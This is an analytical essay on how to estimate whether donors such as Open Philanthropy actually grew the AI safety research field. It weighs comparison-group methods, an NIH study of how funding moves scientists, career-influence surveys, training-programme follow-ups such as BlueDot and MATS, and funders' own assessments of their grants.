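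Students who never heard of the fellowship would make a better comparison group than those who heard of it and did not apply. An analyst could look for such students in departments that did not advertise it, though these departments may also have had fewer people who talked about AI risk.

Spillovers are worst among the closest matches, because the student most similar to a fellow may well share the fellow's office. A matched student at another university is less exposed to spillovers but may differ from the fellow in ways the records do not show. If the match is loose, outside events can also affect the two students differently. ChatGPT probably changed the plans of students working on language more than those of students working on robot arms, so a fellow in language research needs a match in the same field.

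### Universities and countries without grants

An analyst can also compare whole universities. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change at universities that did not receive grants from the change at those that did. Suppose a university with a grant goes from 4 safety researchers to 14, while similar universities without one go from an average of 3 to 8. The first gained ten researchers and the others gained an average of five, so the estimated effect of the grant is five researchers.

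This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the grant, the first department would have gained as many researchers as the others did. If departments tend to grow in proportion to their size instead, it would have reached about 10.7 researchers (4 × 8/3), and the grant added only about 3.3. Similar growth before the grant makes the assumption more believable, but a university that wins a grant in 2016 may have been about to hire someone in safety anyway. For example, Russell was already writing and speaking about AI risk before Open Philanthropy funded his centre at Berkeley.

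A *synthetic control* helps when only one place received the grant and no other closely resembles it. The analyst gives each university without a grant a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that their weighted average follows Berkeley's history as closely as possible up to 2016. To take an invented example, the weights might be 50% for one university, 30% for another and 20% for a third. After 2016, the weighted average serves as an estimate of how Berkeley would have developed without the centre. The method assumes that, without the grant, the weights that fit the earlier years would have continued to fit.

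AI safety has very little history to fit. Before 2016 most computer science departments had one safety researcher or none, and almost any combination of universities will match yearly counts of zero or one. The analyst could instead match departments on their number of machine learning students, their papers on robustness and their hiring in AI, but this assumes that these predict safety research.

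There are also few top universities without grants. In the 2019, 2021 and 2022 classes, 15 of the 24 fellows whom Open Philanthropy profiles were at Berkeley or Stanford. The others were at MIT, Oxford, Cambridge and two Swiss technical universities. An analyst who excludes these universities from the comparison group loses many of the departments most like Berkeley.

People also move between universities. One 2022 fellow took a first degree in Heidelberg and was finishing a master's in Amsterdam before starting at Berkeley. If a grant draws a student like that to California who would otherwise have studied safety in Europe, Berkeley gains a researcher and a European university loses one. Comparing the two universities would show an effect of two researchers, although the field has not grown. Comparing countries has the same problem, and countries also have separate shocks, such as the AI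 Security Institute in Britain and CIFAR's programme in Canada, which started at different times and hired different people.

When a funding change leaves few institutions unaffected, some studies compare institutions that depended on the funder to different degrees. *Science under threat* (2026) compares economists by how heavily their institutions relied on NSF money, following a change in American government policy after which the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. It uses working papers because economists circulate them before peer review, so they show changes in behaviour quickly. Machine learning researchers also post preprints, so a similar study could rank research groups by the share of their budget that the FTX Future Fund had promised and test whether the more dependent groups lost more people after the fund collapsed.

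These comparisons miss any effect that reached every university. If grants paid for a textbook, a conference or an argument that persuaded students everywhere, departments with and without grants would grow together, and subtracting one group's growth from the other's would remove the donors' contribution. Grants could therefore have had a large effect on the field even if their estimated effect on Berkeley is small.

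### Neighbouring topics

Comparing topics instead of universities avoids some of these problems. Fairness and privacy attract the same kinds of researchers as safety, their papers go to the same conferences, and these donors gave them much less attention. An analyst could use difference-in-differences to test whether safety gained researchers faster than fairness did after the grants began, or build a synthetic control from several topics. Both methods require assuming that safety would have followed the same path as the comparison without the grants.

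The release of ChatGPT makes that unlikely. It may have raised interest in every topic involving language models, but misalignment had more room to grow because few people had studied it, while fairness was already well established. US government policy later affected the topics differently too. *Science under threat* describes official scrutiny of researchers who used certain words. If the word "bias" counts against a grant application, fairness research may have shrunk for that reason, and safety would look better by comparison without gaining any researchers.

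The donors also funded some work on the neighbouring topics. One 2019 fellow was studying privacy and bias, and another was looking for ways to scale neural networks to trillions of parameters. One 2021 fellow worked on fairness in multi-stage decisions. The donors had given fellows broad freedom to choose their research, so some of the fellowship's effect may appear in the comparison topics, which were meant to show what would have happened without it.

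Researchers who switch between the topics cause a larger error. Suppose safety and fairness each start with 100 researchers and would each have grown to 150 without grants. If grants persuade 20 people to move from fairness to safety, safety reaches 170 and fairness 130. Difference-in-differences on these totals estimates an effect of 40, twice the number who moved. Tracking individual researchers would reveal the error.

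Donors also choose topics for reasons related to how fast those topics are growing. The comparison understates their effect if they pick neglected topics that would have stayed small, and overstates it if they pick topics that are about to grow quickly. Open Philanthropy has done some of both. It began funding AI safety when few others did, and expanded its funding after better models made the research more productive.

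### What it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) directly estimates how much money it takes to change what biomedical scientists study, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH applicants propose their own subjects, but the agency also issues calls for research on narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds. Open Philanthropy was trying to do something similar in AI.

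The data run from 2002 to 2009, according to Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019). Myers paired each of about 140,000 scientists who might have applied with each call, which gave 20.2 million pairs. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800.

For each pair, he measured how closely the scientist's earlier papers resembled the call. The measure, which the National Library of Medicine also uses to suggest related articles, is

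Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*).

Here *a* and *b* are two documents, and the weight *w*(*j*, *a*) is larger if topic *j* is prominent in document *a* and rare elsewhere. Two papers that both discuss an obscure virus therefore score higher than two that both mention cells.

He then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on this similarity, the money available and the expected number of rivals. If a certain increase in money raises the chance of applying as much as a certain increase in similarity does, scientists treat the two as equivalent. The ratio between them measures how much money it takes to move a scientist a given distance from their earlier work.

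The number of rivals complicates this because an attractive topic draws many applicants. A simple regression would make scientists appear to like competition when they are in fact drawn to the same calls. Myers therefore replaced the actual number of applicants with a predicted number. He estimated each rival's chance of applying from the call's features and the rival's own earlier work, then added up those chances. This works if a rival's earlier work affects other scientists' decisions only by changing the rival's chance of applying.

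Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. NIH would need to offer about four times as much expected funding to persuade a scientist to move one standard deviation further from previous work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, which puts this at an extra $1 million a year.

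One standard deviation is a fairly short distance. In Myers's example, a researcher has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Myers estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change research direction by 30%, which is more than NIH gives in any of its common types of grant.

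Those amounts are inferred from who applied, since NIH never offered anyone $4 million to change subject. The model also assumes that all 140,000 scientists knew about every call. If some didn't apply because they hadn't heard of a call on a distant topic, the model counts them as needing more money to switch, so the real amounts may be lower.

Myers used a different comparison to study what happened to the winners. At NIH, one group of reviewers judges the quality of proposals in a scientific field, while separate institutes, each responsible for certain diseases, pay for them. Two proposals of equal quality can have different chances of winning because one goes to an institute with more money that year. This part of the study used 4,949 applications to targeted calls. A change of one standard deviation in this budgetary luck changed the chance of winning by 17 to 21 percentage points, depending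 on which other factors Myers controlled for.

This deals with selection better than comparing all winners with all losers, because the institute's budget doesn't depend on a scientist's interest in the topic. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years, so the grants changed what scientists worked on only temporarily.

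### From biomedicine to machine learning

The dollar figures should not be carried over to AI safety. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and much of it is useless for a different kind of experiment. A machine learning researcher can often try a new topic with the same computers and some of the same code, and publish the result within a year. Computing is expensive too, but it is rarely specific to one topic. Switching topics therefore probably costs much less, though specialised knowledge, personal taste and colleagues still discourage people from doing it.

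Doctoral students should be cheaper to move into a new field than professors, since they have less to give up. The 2019 fellowships cost about $290,000 per student over five years, or $58,000 a year, far below Myers's extra $1 million. The lower figure may mean that Open Philanthropy was reaching people before they had specialised, or that it was paying people who had already changed fields, so it does not show that the fellowships were good value.

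Similarity probably matters in AI safety too. A call for safety research will mostly attract people whose work is already close to it, such as those who study attacks on classifiers or try to explain what neural networks have learned. They need little money to switch, but they are also the most likely to have switched without it. Researchers whose work is less similar would add more to the field if they joined, but a donor who looks only at the successful applicants will not notice that they stayed away. In either field, the text measure can count relabelled work as a change of topic.

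Analysts need to check more carefully whether a grant's effect fades in machine learning. Researchers who can change topic quickly can also change back quickly, so an analyst should follow grantees for several years after the funding ends. However, company teams and government institutes now hire safety researchers, which gives a former fellow more reason to stay in the field than a biomedical researcher had after a one-off funding call.

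The difference between winners and losers can also fade because the losers catch up. Suppose 75% of a grant's winners were working on safety in both 2021 and 2024, while the share among the losers rose from 30% to 65% after ChatGPT. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 10, just as it would if many of the winners had gone back to their old subjects. But the winners who were working on safety in 2021 may all have stayed, and the grant brought some of them into the field up to three years early. The gap alone can't distinguish these cases, so a study should report the shares for both groups in every year.

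## Reading what researchers say influenced them

Comparing funded and unfunded people requires application records, which funders seldom publish. A questionnaire is much cheaper. Researchers can say which friend, book or workshop got them interested, little of which appears in a list of publications. Their answers about what they would have done otherwise are much less reliable, and most surveys have not pressed them on it.

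### The 2020 survey

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked a selected group of people how they had come to their work. It invited 242 people and paid each of the 217 who replied $200 for about three hours of their time. The survey covered "longtermist" work, which aims to make the distant future go well, so it included people who worked on preventing pandemics or building up the effective altruism movement as well as people in AI safety.

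Open Philanthropy found its respondents by asking advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. As a rule of thumb, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to a favourite organisation to keep that person from being shut out of the field. Invitees also had to be close enough to effective altruism that the questionnaire wouldn't seem strange to them. Some advisers worked at organisations covered in the survey.

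The response rate of about 90% is excellent, but the funder chose whom to invite. According to Open Philanthropy, 44% of respondents had an undergraduate degree from one of 15 leading universities, compared with about 15% in a broader 2019 survey of effective altruists. Someone who came to safety research through a supervisor at an ordinary computer science department was unlikely to be invited.

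The main question asked respondents to list everything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, beyond what was normal for people of similar ability and background. They then picked the four items that had mattered most. The instructions told them not to worry, while brainstorming, about whether something else would have had the same effect. A later part of the survey asked about that, but none of Open Philanthropy's published measures uses the answers.

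The result was 867 listings, about four per person. Only 38% named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group. The rest included "EA community", medical school and supportive families. Few people listed any one name. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, was listed by fewer than 16 people but still ranked third among organisations and other named influences before any weighting.

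Respondents also rated 34 influences from a list, and Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into *impact points*. "Slightly helped" earned an influence 1 point, "helped" earned 3 and "helped a lot" earned 10, with matching negative scores for harm. Each person could use the top rating three times. If *p*(*r*, *i*) is the number of points that respondent *r* gave to influence *i*, then

share of influence *i* = Σᵣ *p*(*r*, *i*) / Σⱼ Σᵣ *p*(*r*, *j*).

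Three people whom a workshop helped a lot therefore count as much as thirty whom it helped slightly, but this ten-to-one ratio is a guess. Open Philanthropy also calculated scores that gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought more valuable. This raised OpenAI's score, because its employees tended to have high weights and to rate it well.

Impact points can rank influences but can't measure their combined effect, because the shares add up to 100% whether the influences changed every respondent's career or hardly changed any.

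No influence received more than 10% of the points, and the highest-scoring influence scored about 40 times as high as the lowest. Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be over 100 times as important as the others. Researchers also spread credit across different kinds of influence.

| Type of influence | Share of named items in people's top four | Share of credit among the 34 listed influences |
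|---|---|---|
| Organisations | About 40% | 60–70% |
| Particular people | About 30% | Not on the list |
| Books, blogs and other writing | About 15% | 20–30% |
| Local groups and online forums | About 10% | 10–20% |

Organisations account for 40% of the listings that named something specific, and about 15% of all 867 listings. But some of the credit for particular people may belong to organisations too, since a respondent who lists a friend may have met that friend at a workshop a donor paid for.

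### How the answers depend on the question

Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list, and 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. It wrote in its report that its own ranking "should perhaps be mostly ignored". Respondents may have been crediting it for other organisations on the list that it funded. It could also see who had written each answer, which gave anyone hoping for a grant a reason to rate it generously.

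A list of options can also change people's answers when they have nothing to gain. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named an organisation, a piece of writing or a forum unprompted among their top four influences, then left it out and chose a different one from the list. Open Philanthropy suspects that people asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes say whether they like it instead. The list may equally have reminded respondents of something important, so the unprompted answers aren't always better.

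Eli Rose, who ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, describes the results in *Introduction & Takeaways* as "primarily data about success stories". Suppose a course teaches 1,000 people, 50 of whom were going into safety research anyway. All 50 do so and remember the course as a turning point. A survey of the field will then include 50 people who credit the course, even though it added no researchers to the field. The other 950, including anyone the course discouraged, don't receive the questionnaire.

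Memory can bias the answers in either direction. Open Philanthropy warns that people may remember their past beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. A researcher who thinks she was always worried about AI will give too little credit to the reading group that changed her mind. Another researcher may give the group too much credit because all her friends come from it.

Rose thinks that most of the influences the survey recorded took effect between 2015 and 2018, before GPT-3 or ChatGPT could have drawn anyone into the field. That timing helps separate the effect of donors from other causes, but it also means the survey covers only a small part of the field's growth.

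### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 respondents, including staff at AI companies and at technical and policy organisations, as well as people early in their careers who seemed promising. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the results. Some of the unprompted answers about the top four influences were as follows:

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
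|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and rationality | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FTX Future Fund | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Altogether, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team was funding.

The funder can therefore appear to have influenced either 4% or 60% of these people. The 4% understates its reach, because a student who joins a university group may not know who pays the organisers. The 60% is flawed because it counts everyone who named a grantee, however little that grantee depended on the grant. Some programmes began with little money. 80,000 Hours notes, for example, that MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. If a group would have met without the grant but held fewer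 events, only part of its influence is due to the funding.

Bergal says her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations. Some may also have had the funder's programmes in mind because the funder was asking. The recruitment could have a large effect. For example, if half the respondents came through such organisations and 90% of them named a funded programme, compared with 30% of the others, the survey would find 60%. At the same rates, if only a fifth of the whole field had come through those organisations, the true share would be 42%. Bergal says her team tries to correct for some of these effects, but the published 60% is uncorrected.

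The question is also biased towards causes that have a name. Neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT appears in the published list of common influences, partly because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. But a student who was impressed by GPT-3 and then looked for a reading group will probably list the reading group, because she met people and made plans there. Without GPT-3, she might never have looked for it. Background causes such as progress in AI are easy to leave out of a personal history, but they are the causes an analyst most needs to separate from the donors' money.

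### From 60% to the growth of the field

In its article on field-building, 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth in AI safety to language models but doubts that the field would have grown "nearly as much" without active field-building. As evidence, it says that over 60% of several hundred people in the 2023 survey of the field cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice to work on AI safety.

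Bergal gives 60%, not "over 60%", and her respondents worked, or were likely to work, on catastrophic risks in general, so some may not have been in AI safety. More importantly, 80,000 Hours treats an important influence as a necessary one. If *q* is the share of the 60% who would not have entered the field without the programme they named, those programmes were necessary for 0.6 × *q* of the respondents.

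| Share of the 60% who needed the programme | Share of all respondents who needed it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 54% |

The survey is equally consistent with every row of this table. It does not even set an upper limit of 60%, because a programme could have been necessary for someone who listed four other things. A reader who already believes *q* is high will find the 60% impressive, but a sceptic can accept it and still think most of these people would have entered the field anyway.

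80,000 Hours' conclusion still has some support. The respondents could have listed anything, including parents and temperament, and most of them still named a programme, which would be odd if the programmes had made no difference. The people who entered early also went on to hire and teach others, so losing even 18% of them might have reduced the field's later growth by more than 18%. The survey makes an effect of zero hard to believe, but it can't distinguish an effect of 6% from one of 54%, and the claim about growth depends on the size of the effect.

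The article is not independent evidence either. 80,000 Hours receives money from the same funder, was the second most common answer in the survey, and thanks Bergal for comments on a draft.

For illustration, 80,000 Hours refers readers to career histories collected by Bergal, who describes them as somewhat cherry-picked. They are more informative about counterfactuals than the percentages are, because several people say what else they might have done. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. He says a call with 80,000 Hours made him less perfectionist about a career in safety and connected him with people in the field, some of whom he already knew. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, says the people around her at Oxford may have led her to take AI safety seriously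 about six months sooner.

Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But he had received a book about superintelligent AI in 2015 and had studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, so he would probably be in the field without MATS, perhaps working for another organisation. If so, MATS gave the field a new organisation without adding Hobbhahn to its number of researchers. How many of Apollo's employees it added depends on where they would otherwise be working.

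### How many careers BlueDot changed

80,000 Hours also estimates the effect of a single organisation, BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached over 7,000 people. It starts from the nearly 1,000 alumni who now work full time on AI safety. If the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, 80,000 Hours reasons, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The calculation is

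additional careers = alumni in AI safety jobs × share who would not otherwise have one.

80,000 Hours presents the 10% as a modest assumption but gives no evidence for it. In a footnote, it discusses other complications, such as alumni who will later leave the field and the work of course facilitators outside BlueDot's staff, but these all matter less than the percentage.

| Share who would not otherwise be in the field | Additional careers | Careers per member of a seven-person team |
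|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 3 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 30% | 300 | 43 |

80,000 Hours was arguing that field-building is a good career, and the exact percentage hardly matters to that argument. Even at 2%, seven people would have brought 20 others into the field. The argument at 2% looks weaker with newer figures from BlueDot Impact, which list 20 staff and more than 10,000 people trained. If the same proportion of students found safety jobs, about 1,400 would have done so, and 2% of that is 28 careers. However, many of the 20 staff presumably arrived too recently to have contributed much to that total.

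An estimate of 20 careers would explain much less of the field's growth than an estimate of 300. The phrase "10% more likely" adds to the uncertainty. If it means that each of the 7,000 students became ten percentage points more likely to enter the field, BlueDot added 700 people. An evaluator should ask directly what share of the alumni now in the field would otherwise be working elsewhere.

BlueDot's 2022 alignment course gives some evidence about that share. The organisers accepted 342 people, of whom 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, they used a survey and public profiles to update the count and found 123 working in the field. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and the organisers judged that most of these would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already hoped to work in the field, and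 the organisers credited the course with helping them enter it sooner.

Twenty out of 123 is 16%, or about 160 careers if the same share held for all of BlueDot's alumni. But the organisers were assessing their own course, and ChatGPT came out between the applications and the follow-up. If half of the 20 would have changed their plans in 2023 anyway, the share falls to 8%. If a quarter of the 85 would have given up without the course, it rises to about 33%. On this evidence 2% looks too low and 10% is reasonable, at least for 2022. Later students had more ways into the field, so the share may be smaller for them.

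The course's main effect may have been that people entered the field sooner. If the 85 people entered one year sooner on average, the course added 85 researcher-years through them. The 20 who supposedly needed the course would have to work full-time for more than four years to add as many.

### Follow-up surveys of training programmes

Training programmes usually report where their alumni work. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role. Going by the figures 80,000 Hours used, about 14% of BlueDot's students have full-time AI safety jobs, so the 25% must include other work or cover different students.

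MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. In most cohorts, at least 90% of the respondents whom MATS could assign to a cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS treats this as an upper bound, because alumni chose whether to reply and successful ones were more likely to. Something also seems wrong with the categories. For the latest cohort, the analysis places 17 of 18 respondents at an AI safety organisation and all 18 at a frontier AI company, while its written summary gives a range of 50% to over 80% for safety organisations.

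Missing replies alone can make such figures nearly useless. An earlier MATS survey had a response rate of 46%. If 80% of respondents to a survey like that were in AI safety, the share among all alumni could be from 37%, if none of the nonrespondents were, to 91%, if all of them were. Looking up the nonrespondents online would narrow the range with little effort.

The 2025 survey is more useful on how MATS helped. Improved research skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, professional contacts with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. Better skills can let an organisation fill a job it would otherwise have left empty, but a better CV or reference may only decide which of two good candidates gets the job. In that case, an alumna would be right that she owed her job to MATS, but MATS would have added no one to the field unless the other candidate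 also found a job in it.

In the earlier survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone who thinks there was a one-in-ten chance of that can honestly answer "possibly", so the combined figure is very weak evidence of MATS's effect. Alumni gave a much more specific answer about stipends, with about 30% saying they would have taken part without one. Those people did not need the stipend, though donors may still have had to pay for the mentoring, offices and staff that attracted them.

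None of the larger training programmes seems to have published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. MATS would have plenty of data for one, since about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort and it scored many of the applicants numerically.

### Professors who received research grants

There seems to be no comparable public survey of academics whom donors paid to work on AI safety, and the two Open Philanthropy surveys are not a substitute for one. In 2020, 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were studying for one, but *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the group as fairly young on average. Advisers recommended people they knew through a network in or near effective altruism, so a robotics professor who won a safety grant in 2016 but never went to an effective altruism conference would probably not have been recommended.

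The questions would suit such a professor badly in any case, because she was choosing between two research projects, not between AI safety and a job in finance, and perhaps spent only a fifth of her time on the project the donor liked. Anyone surveying academic grantees would need to ask how they divided their research time before and after the grant, what they would have proposed to another funder, and whether the students the grant paid for would have joined the group without it. The students should answer separately, because a supervisor may not know what else they were considering.

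So neither the 4% who named Open Philanthropy nor the 60% is evidence of whether its research grants worked. The 60% mostly reflects university groups, career advice and conferences, so an analyst who applied it to the donors' whole budget would be using one kind of grant to estimate the effect of another.

### Asking about the alternative

A better survey would randomly sample researchers who published safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. That sample would include professors and company staff whom no adviser would have thought to recommend. Someone other than a funder should collect the answers and keep them anonymous. The survey should ask for influences first and show a list of programmes afterwards, since the list changed the ranking so much in 2020.

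The questions should describe a definite alternative, such as "If the donor had turned you down, what would you have been doing two years later?" This makes the respondent think about other offers, other supervisors and savings, whereas "How important was the fellowship?" invites her to express gratitude. She can divide 100% probability among a few possibilities, such as the same research with other money, different safety research, work on making AI more capable, and a job outside research. Asking what other offers she had also helps, because an analyst can check those.

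Her answer is about one donor's refusal. She would find it much harder to imagine a world with no philanthropic funding, where her supervisor's research group might not exist.

The survey should also ask fellows how much later they would have entered the field without the award. A hypothetical fellow might give these answers about the five years after her award.

| If the donor had turned her down | Probability | Researcher-years lost |
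|---|---|---|
| She would have entered at the same time | 40% | 0 |
| She would have entered one year later | 30% | 1 |
| She would have entered three years later | 20% | 3 |
| She would not have entered within five years | 10% | 5 |

The expected loss is (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 3) + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 researcher-years. The effect on headcount depends on when it is measured. Two years after the award, there is a 30% chance that she is in the field only because of the fellowship, and at the end of the five years, the chance is 10%. If a survey had asked only whether the fellowship was necessary, she could reasonably have answered either yes or no.

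The best time to ask applicants about their plans is before the donor decides. An applicant in 2021 doesn't know that safety research will become her career, so she can't rewrite her earlier plans to fit. BlueDot's organisers could separate the 20 from the 85 because the application form had asked about career plans. But applicants want the money, so they will play down their alternatives if they think the donor prefers people who need it, or promise to work on safety whatever happens if they think it prefers dedication. The donor should therefore tell applicants that the selectors won't see these answers, and have someone else hold the answers until the awards are final.

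The rejected applicants' later careers then show how accurate the predictions were. Suppose all applicants put their chance of working on AI safety without the grant at 30% on average, but two years later 50% of the rejected applicants and 80% of the winners are doing so. Taking the winners' predictions at face value would give an effect of 50 percentage points. The effect is 30 points if the winners underestimated their chances by as much as the rejected applicants did. This correction also allows for events that applicants in 2021 could not have predicted, such as ChatGPT's release.

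## Reading funders' assessments of their own grants

Donors already hold much of the information such a survey would have to collect, but they rarely publish it. The most detailed assessment they have published concerns a small grant. In April 2017, Open Philanthropy assessed its $1,186,000 contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, whose 37 projects had been running for a year and a half by then.

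### Eight projects below the bar

Open Philanthropy first raised the idea of a grant near the end of the competition's first round of review. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the 37 eventual winners were "below the bar", so the institute probably would not have funded them with its own money. Open Philanthropy did not claim credit for all eight, because the institute might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller.

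The institute may well have done so. It had already lowered the average grant to fund more projects, a decision that worried some applicants. Spreading $6 million over the 37 projects instead of $7.2 million would have reduced the average from roughly $65,000 a year to $54,000, assuming each project ran for three years. Open Philanthropy's money would then have funded no additional projects, though an extra $11,000 a year per project might have let some grantees pay a student for longer.

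Based on their first-year reports, six of the eight projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This helps a donor judge how good the marginal projects were, but not whether they needed its money.

Open Philanthropy also affected the competition through Dario Amodei, its adviser on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that the ten would have failed in the first round without him, so it largely credited its own involvement with the four grants. That is fair for those four projects, but Amodei probably affected which projects won more than how many won, because the panel had a limited sum and each of these grants left less for other proposals.

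The same adviser supported all ten proposals, so the other six could serve as a small comparison group. Four of the six lost in the final round, and the other two either lost or withdrew. Open Philanthropy does not report what those six applicants later studied.

It did sort most of the winning projects by how promising they looked and, for some, by whether they had needed the competition.

| Open Philanthropy's description | Projects | Would they have happened without the competition? |
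|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | Not stated |
| Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
| People and groups in the effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Not stated |
| Not described | 8 | Not stated |

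The last row is the remainder, assuming the groups don't overlap. Open Philanthropy does not say which rows contain the eight projects that were below the bar. Daniel Dewey, who judged how promising the projects were, had fairly low confidence in his judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

### One donor's share and the whole competition

Open Philanthropy hoped that the competition had made safety research look more legitimate and had prompted researchers in neighbouring subjects to consider it. It thought its own money had probably added relatively little to these benefits, because the competition would have gone ahead anyway. But the competition would not have happened without Musk's money, which was also philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy's assessment of its own contribution doesn't show that philanthropy as a whole did little for the field.

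Putting numbers on Open Philanthropy's phrases shows how far apart the two effects can be. The percentages below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Projects | Number | Assumed chance of happening without the competition | Projects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most promising (4 + 9) | 13 | 20% | 10.4 |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | 60% | 3.2 |
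| All others | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Total | 37 | | 21.6 |

On these assumptions, the competition as a whole added about 22 projects, or 58% of those it funded. To estimate Open Philanthropy's share, suppose the institute would have funded two of the eight projects below the bar by trimming other grants. The other six then depended on Open Philanthropy to win a grant. If 58% of those six would not have gone ahead with other money, Open Philanthropy's contribution added about 3.5 projects.

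That happens to be close to Open Philanthropy's one-sixth share of the money, but it would not be if the institute had found room for all eight projects, or for none. A proportional share would be an especially poor estimate of Open Philanthropy's part in the competition's effect on the reputation of safety research. The open letter, Musk's pledge and most of the press coverage did not depend on Open Philanthropy, so its share of that effect could be close to zero.

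The figure may be higher than 22 when the comparison is with a world without any philanthropic grants. The eight grantees in the effective altruism community might have managed without the competition because other donors would have supported them. If so, their projects would have been much less likely without any philanthropy. Lowering their assumed chance of going ahead from 60% to 10% raises the number of added projects from 21.6 to 25.6. These eight grants therefore look like poor value in an assessment of the competition alone, but much more useful in an assessment of philanthropy as a whole.

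All of these are counts of projects, and the assessment has no count of people. A project that needed the grant could still employ a professor who was already in the field, or one who relabelled existing work. The assessment also reports the institute's figures of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshops include those in which grantees only took part, so many may have happened without the grants.

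### Later claims about early funding

Open Philanthropy's later statements are bolder and contain fewer numbers. In its review of 2023, Berger wrote that without Open Philanthropy's work to develop the field, he thought "fewer people with AI experience would have been positioned to help" when governments became interested. This is a counterfactual claim, but Berger does not estimate how many fewer, so it would be true whether the grants had added 10 people or 1,000.

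A year later, Berger called the organisation's early view of AI, and the field-building it paid for, "very prescient in hindsight". He had good grounds, since in 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. But foresight is different from influence, because a donor who correctly expects a subject to become important will see it grow even if the grants do nothing.

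Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) repeats the claim that the organisation "jumpstarted the field" from 2015 onwards. Berger writes that he had struggled for years to describe the organisation's record crisply, and that staff then compiled a short list of its biggest successes for its change of name. His main evidence on AI is the history of MATS, which was still a student side project when it got a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first full cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each.

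The history of MATS shows that a small early grant can precede a large programme. Berger chose MATS because it had succeeded, so a reader would need to know what became of the other small grants from the same period to learn how often that happens. He also doesn't say whether, without the grant, the students would have found another donor or started a year later.

The claim's starting date is also a problem. In 2015, Open Philanthropy funded the field only through its share of the competition, and its own assessment found that this share probably had only a small wider effect. If Open Philanthropy did jumpstart the field, it must have done so mostly with later grants.

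The 2017 and 2026 statements are compatible, since the first covers a single grant after 18 months and the second covers a decade of grants, many of which had time to show results. But the 2017 assessment included figures that readers could use to argue against the grant, while the 2026 letter includes only favourable examples.

The word "jumpstarted" is also consistent with a field that would have grown anyway. Someone quoted in Asya Bergal's 2026 post says that a Coefficient Giving grant and a fellowship "jumpstarted" their career in AI governance, but that they would probably have ended up there regardless. If everyone in the field were like this person, the grants would have added many researcher-years by bringing people in earlier, but few people to today's headcount.

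### Research grants and capacity-building

Bergal is unusual among funders in comparing types of grant. She joined Open Philanthropy's grantmaking staff in 2021 and split her time equally between technical safety research and capacity-building, the organisation's term for field-building. She later moved fully to capacity-building, partly because that team seemed to her "several times (maybe an order of magnitude)" more impactful. She thinks the gap has since narrowed because opportunities in technical research are significantly better than they were in 2021, but she gives no new ratio.

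Bergal's estimate deserves some weight because she had done both jobs and changed her own work in response. It also fits with Berger's disappointment in the early technical grants, but the two are colleagues who have discussed those grants, so their views are not independent. Bergal says she has no rigorous method for comparing capacity-building with direct work.

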